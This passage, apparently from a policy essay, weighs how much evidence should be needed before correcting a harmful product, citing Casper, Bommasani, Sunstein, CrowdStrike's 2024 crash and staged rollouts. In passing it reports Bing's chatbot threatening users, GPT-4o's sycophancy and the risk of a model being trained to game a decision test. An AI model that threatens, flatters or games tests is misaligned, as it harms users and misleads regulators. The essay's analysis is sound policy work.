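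The study was also too small to rule out a modest risk, with 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 50 had an extra tumor. Larger studies would help, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a study with 200 rats.

Douglas concludes that scientists should consider the consequences of error throughout their work, because policymakers never see most of the choices scientists make. The danger is that scientists with an interest in the result will let it influence those choices. The paper industry requested the 1990 review, and Maine relaxed its dioxin rules afterward. Douglas does not defend wishful interpretation, but outsiders may find it hard to distinguish from a considered judgment about borderline slides.

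Reporting results with and without the disputed cases would reduce this danger. Pathologists could give one tumor count that includes every borderline growth and another that excludes them all. OpenAI could do the same with replies to people in crisis when its clinicians disagreed about them. If both counts lead to the same decision, the dispute doesn't matter. If they don't, the decision-makers know that their choice depends on how the disputed cases are classified.

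This would not remove every value judgment. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* argues that scientists who advise policymakers have to make them for practical reasons. An adviser writing a one-page brief, for instance, must decide which uncertainties to mention. Nobody can therefore follow Jeffrey's division of labor completely, but it is a useful aim, especially when the same evidence has to serve several decisions.

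### When a demand for evidence is a way to delay

We have assumed so far that everyone wants the right answer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that industries facing regulation often ask for more evidence to postpone it. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay regulation, later described the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay".

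Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence on AI is biased. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never issued a public report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Harms that are easy to measure get more attention than subtle ones. A good record can also mislead when failures are rare and severe. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, but nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

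Researchers may depend on the companies too. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had worked for or received funding from large technology companies. *Smokescreen* adds that the comparison with tobacco has limits, since some leading figures in AI themselves warn of its risks.

These precedents do not show how often a request for more evidence is a tactic. People remember tobacco because the industry was wrong. GM also asked for better evidence in the X-car case, and tests of hundreds of cars supported the company. A company's motive is a good reason to check its argument carefully, but it doesn't show whether the product is dangerous.

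*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) also found no sign that companies were trying to overwhelm regulators with technical material, a tactic critics had expected. The study analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations supplied significantly more research and legal sources. The study covers only written comments, so it cannot show what companies achieve through lobbying or by funding research. A company that wants delay may also prefer asking for evidence to supplying it.

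Casper and colleagues mainly discuss laws against harms that may not have happened yet, so their argument applies only partly to correcting behavior that people have already seen. Once a car has driven past a school bus, the behavior is no longer hypothetical. Waiting also provides more information than it would for an unprecedented disaster, because a product in use keeps producing data.

The tobacco precedent fits product corrections better than the climate one does. By 1964, according to Hill, a US government committee had found the link between smoking and lung cancer in 36 studies. The dispute was about whether smoking caused the extra cancers among smokers, and further delay did harm because people went on smoking. The GM ignition switch case is partly similar. GM told NHTSA that it saw no particular pattern, while its own files contained evidence that the switch was weak.

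A company that asks for more time to gather evidence should be able to name the data it needs, the result that would make it correct the product, and the date on which it will decide. Medtronic, for instance, could have said in March 2007 how many broken wires would make it stop selling the Fidelis. These details help distinguish a useful request for evidence from a delaying one. A company that can't provide them may still be sincere, but it hasn't given anyone a good reason to wait.

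### Strong evidence before drastic measures

The statement Casper and colleagues criticize most is more moderate than their tobacco examples might suggest. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) say that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. They worry that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. But they also want more transparency, continuous monitoring of models in use, and a system for reporting harm.

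Casper and colleagues reply that the statement's milestones are too vague to act on, and that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed business affiliations. One was a vice president at Meta. The statement's authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations. Readers should have known this from the start, but Hill made the same argument for strong evidence before drastic action, and it does not depend on who pays the people making it.

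The two groups agree on more than this dispute suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which cover what a company may do with an AI system, from process rules, which cover how it goes about its work. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition facts on the label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

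For a product already in use, process rules would include keeping logs, counting how often a risky situation arises (such as a Waymo meeting a stopped school bus), and giving outside researchers access. Researchers who try to get around an AI model's safeguards currently usually break the developer's terms of service, and may lose access or face legal action. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for good-faith work of this kind.

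It is less clear what counts as "highly committal". A permanent ban obviously does, but the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted only 19 days and still cut off every customer. Because a measure that is easy to reverse can still be very disruptive while it lasts, the standard of proof should reflect both how reversible the measure is and how much disruption it causes.

Bommasani and colleagues also recommend measuring marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to that of existing technologies such as search engines. This is the same comparison as harm above the baseline rate, and it has the same weakness, which is that someone must choose the baseline. Strong evidence does not require a count of victims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) includes simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with historical cases among the evidence that policymakers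 should use. The FAA could have gathered this kind of evidence on the 737 MAX by running simulator trials.

### When the correction does the damage

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues against the opposite demand, that a company or government should act against any serious danger nobody has ruled out. He says a strong version of this "precautionary principle" cannot guide anyone, because action and inaction both carry risks. Strict testing of new medicines, for example, protects patients from dangerous drugs but deprives others of drugs that would have saved them. The principle seems clear only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

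A pause in Waymo's service could itself cause harm if its passengers switched to more dangerous cars. But Sunstein's argument works only against a rule that ignores the harm precautions do. The cost rule includes that harm and can still justify acting on weak evidence. Sunstein also accepts extra caution about potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

A faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike shows the harm a hasty correction can do. CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack, and the company frequently sends it new detection rules to protect customers from new techniques. On July 19, 2024, it released rules aimed at a method that attackers had recently begun to use. One of the rules looked for a 21st piece of information when the software supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read memory it should not have, and Windows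 crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, an automated check had approved the update because of a bug in the check, and earlier rules of the same type had worked. The company let customers delay new versions of the main software but sent detection rules to everyone at once.

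Testing the new rules on a handful of machines would have prevented most of this, because the fault crashed nearly every computer that loaded the rules. Even if the fault had affected only 1 computer in 100, a trial on 300 would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one crash.

The trial would have left customers without the new rules for perhaps an hour. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion. If one update in 10,000 caused losses of that size, testing every update for an hour would be worthwhile unless the delay cost customers more than about $540,000 an hour on average. The delay might cost more than that during a fast-moving attack, so a company could reasonably keep a quicker procedure for emergencies.

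CrowdStrike was right that attackers were using the technique. Requiring statistical proof that the attacks were becoming more common would not have prevented the crash. The company needed better evidence about its remedy, which it could have had within minutes. The case therefore supports testing corrections much more than it supports waiting until the harm reaches statistical significance.

### A low threshold for temporary measures

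One way to divide the burden of proof is to require little evidence for an inquiry, somewhat more for a temporary restriction, and much more for permanent removal. Hill's three examples suggest this division, as does the distinction between substantive and process rules. For the delivery robots, the cost rule put the threshold for a speed limit at 10%. Under the same rule, a withdrawal that cost three times as much as leaving the flaw alone would need a probability above 75%.

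However, inquiries take up scarce staff, and temporary restrictions tend to outlast their purpose. Officials may be blamed for the next injury if they lift a restriction too early, but they are unlikely to be blamed for leaving it in place. A regulator could therefore impose a permanent restriction without meeting the higher standard.

An expiry date on the restriction would help, but a company could withhold the data that would justify an extension and wait for the restriction to lapse. The expiry date should be postponed if the company is late with its data. Companies can also offer a weak interim measure to avoid a stronger one. GM, for example, told dealers to suggest lighter key rings, which cost the company almost nothing and left the ignition switch unchanged.

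### Moving the burden after a credible signal

Another proposal is to make the operator supply the evidence once there is a credible sign of harm. Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who study the effects of digital technology, suggest a version they call "minimum viable evidence". According to the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, less evidence of harm would be needed to start testing safer designs if a company obstructed independent research and was not open about its own safety tests. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts could decide how much evidence is enough.

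This removes some of the reward for secrecy. At present, a company that refuses to share data can point to the lack of evidence as a reason to change nothing. The proposal lowers the threshold only for trying out a change, not for banning a product. Ravi Iyer, a technology psychologist, would go further. Computer Weekly's *Platforms must shoulder burden of proof for social media design* reports that he told British members of parliament that social media companies should bear the burden of proof for safer features.

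Casper and colleagues propose requiring AI developers to assess the risks of their most advanced systems, commission independent assessments, and report on what happens after release. Courts could compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. Developers would then have to supply evidence, but not necessarily prove that a model was safe before selling it. Without a requirement to supply evidence, a company has a reason not to write down its worries, because lawyers could later use them against it.

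Answering signals is expensive when most of them are false alarms. Suppose a regulator receives ten signals, one of them real, and each company spends $200,000 on its answer. Assuming the answers reliably expose the real flaw, the $2 million is well spent only if that flaw would do more than $2 million of harm. Small companies would suffer most because they have less data and less money to collect more.

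A fairer standard of proof would require a company to show that failures are rarer than a stated limit, rather than give a guarantee like the one Austin's school district wanted from Waymo. A company may be unable to show even that when the limit is very low, as it often is for language models.

Critics could abuse the rule by organizing complaints. Publicity alone can also multiply complaints, as it did with GM's X-cars, so a simple count would be a poor trigger. A recorded event, a failure that engineers can reproduce, or similar reports from people who had not heard about the problem would be harder to fake. Companies could claim to cooperate while delivering data in an unusable form, or cite privacy to withhold it. Privacy is sometimes a good reason, so the panel would need access to a confidential sample to check whether it applies.

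### Triggers and deadlines fixed in advance

Bommasani and colleagues propose a "blueprint" that matches conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to possible policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a danger is may still agree on what to do if it appears. The same approach could work for a single product. Before releasing its November 2025 patch, Waymo could have promised to route its cars away from school bus stops if any patched car passed another stopped bus. The violation on December 1 would then have triggered the rerouting, and the district would not have had to repeat its request for a pause three days later.

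Even a sound product will eventually set off a fixed trigger by chance, so the company should either set the trigger to limit false alarms over the whole monitoring program or accept a few needless slowdowns in order to act quickly. A trigger also cannot catch a flaw that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI had no sycophancy score for GPT-4o before April 2025, so it could not have set a limit on one.

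When a decision depends on a number, people have a reason to manipulate that number. A company might record a collision as a "contact", stop looking for incidents as it nears the limit, or train its model to do well on the test used for the decision. Independent audits would make this harder but would add to the cost.

A deadline can also fail because officials may just set another one if the evidence is still inconclusive. The rule should say beforehand what happens in that case, which means deciding which side has to prove its case. An interim restriction that addresses a serious harm and imposes little burden should usually take effect unless the company has shown that it is unnecessary. If the proposal is to permanently remove a product that people depend on, the product should usually stay on the market while the evidence is inconclusive.

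### Releasing a fix in stages

After the July 2024 crash, CrowdStrike began releasing detection rules to small groups of computers before sending them to everyone. A staged release limits the damage from a bad fix, but it leaves users who receive it later with the original flaw for longer.

Suppose an online service has 10 million uses a day and a flaw that harms 100 extra people daily. The company sends its fix to 1% of users on the first day, 10% on the second and everyone on the third. If the fix works, staging it results in 189 more people harmed than releasing it immediately. But if the fix has a new fault that harms someone once in 10,000 uses, and staff notice and reverse it after a day, an immediate release would harm 1,000 people. A staged release would harm 109, 10 through the new fault and 99 through the old flaw. On these figures, staging does less harm on average only if the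 chance of such a fault is above about 17%.

The result changes if the new fault does all its damage at once, as CrowdStrike's did. Each stage can then last an hour instead of a day, so the delay in rolling out a good fix harms about 8 people instead of 189. Staging is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 1%. Slow stages make more sense when damage takes time to appear and is hard to undo, as with a drug or an implanted device.

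A company could misuse a staged rollout by choosing an easy first group. Waymo might try a patch on quiet streets, or an AI developer might try one on its own employees, and neither would learn much about how the fix works for other users. The company could also announce that a fix was "rolling out" and leave most customers waiting for months. Choosing the first group at random and publishing an end date would address both problems. Random selection is less suitable when some people are in much greater danger, because they may need the fix first.

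Attackers can compare patched software with the old version to find the security flaw, then exploit it against anyone still waiting for the patch. A company that releases a security patch in stages over several weeks may therefore put its last customers at more risk than they faced before the patch existed.
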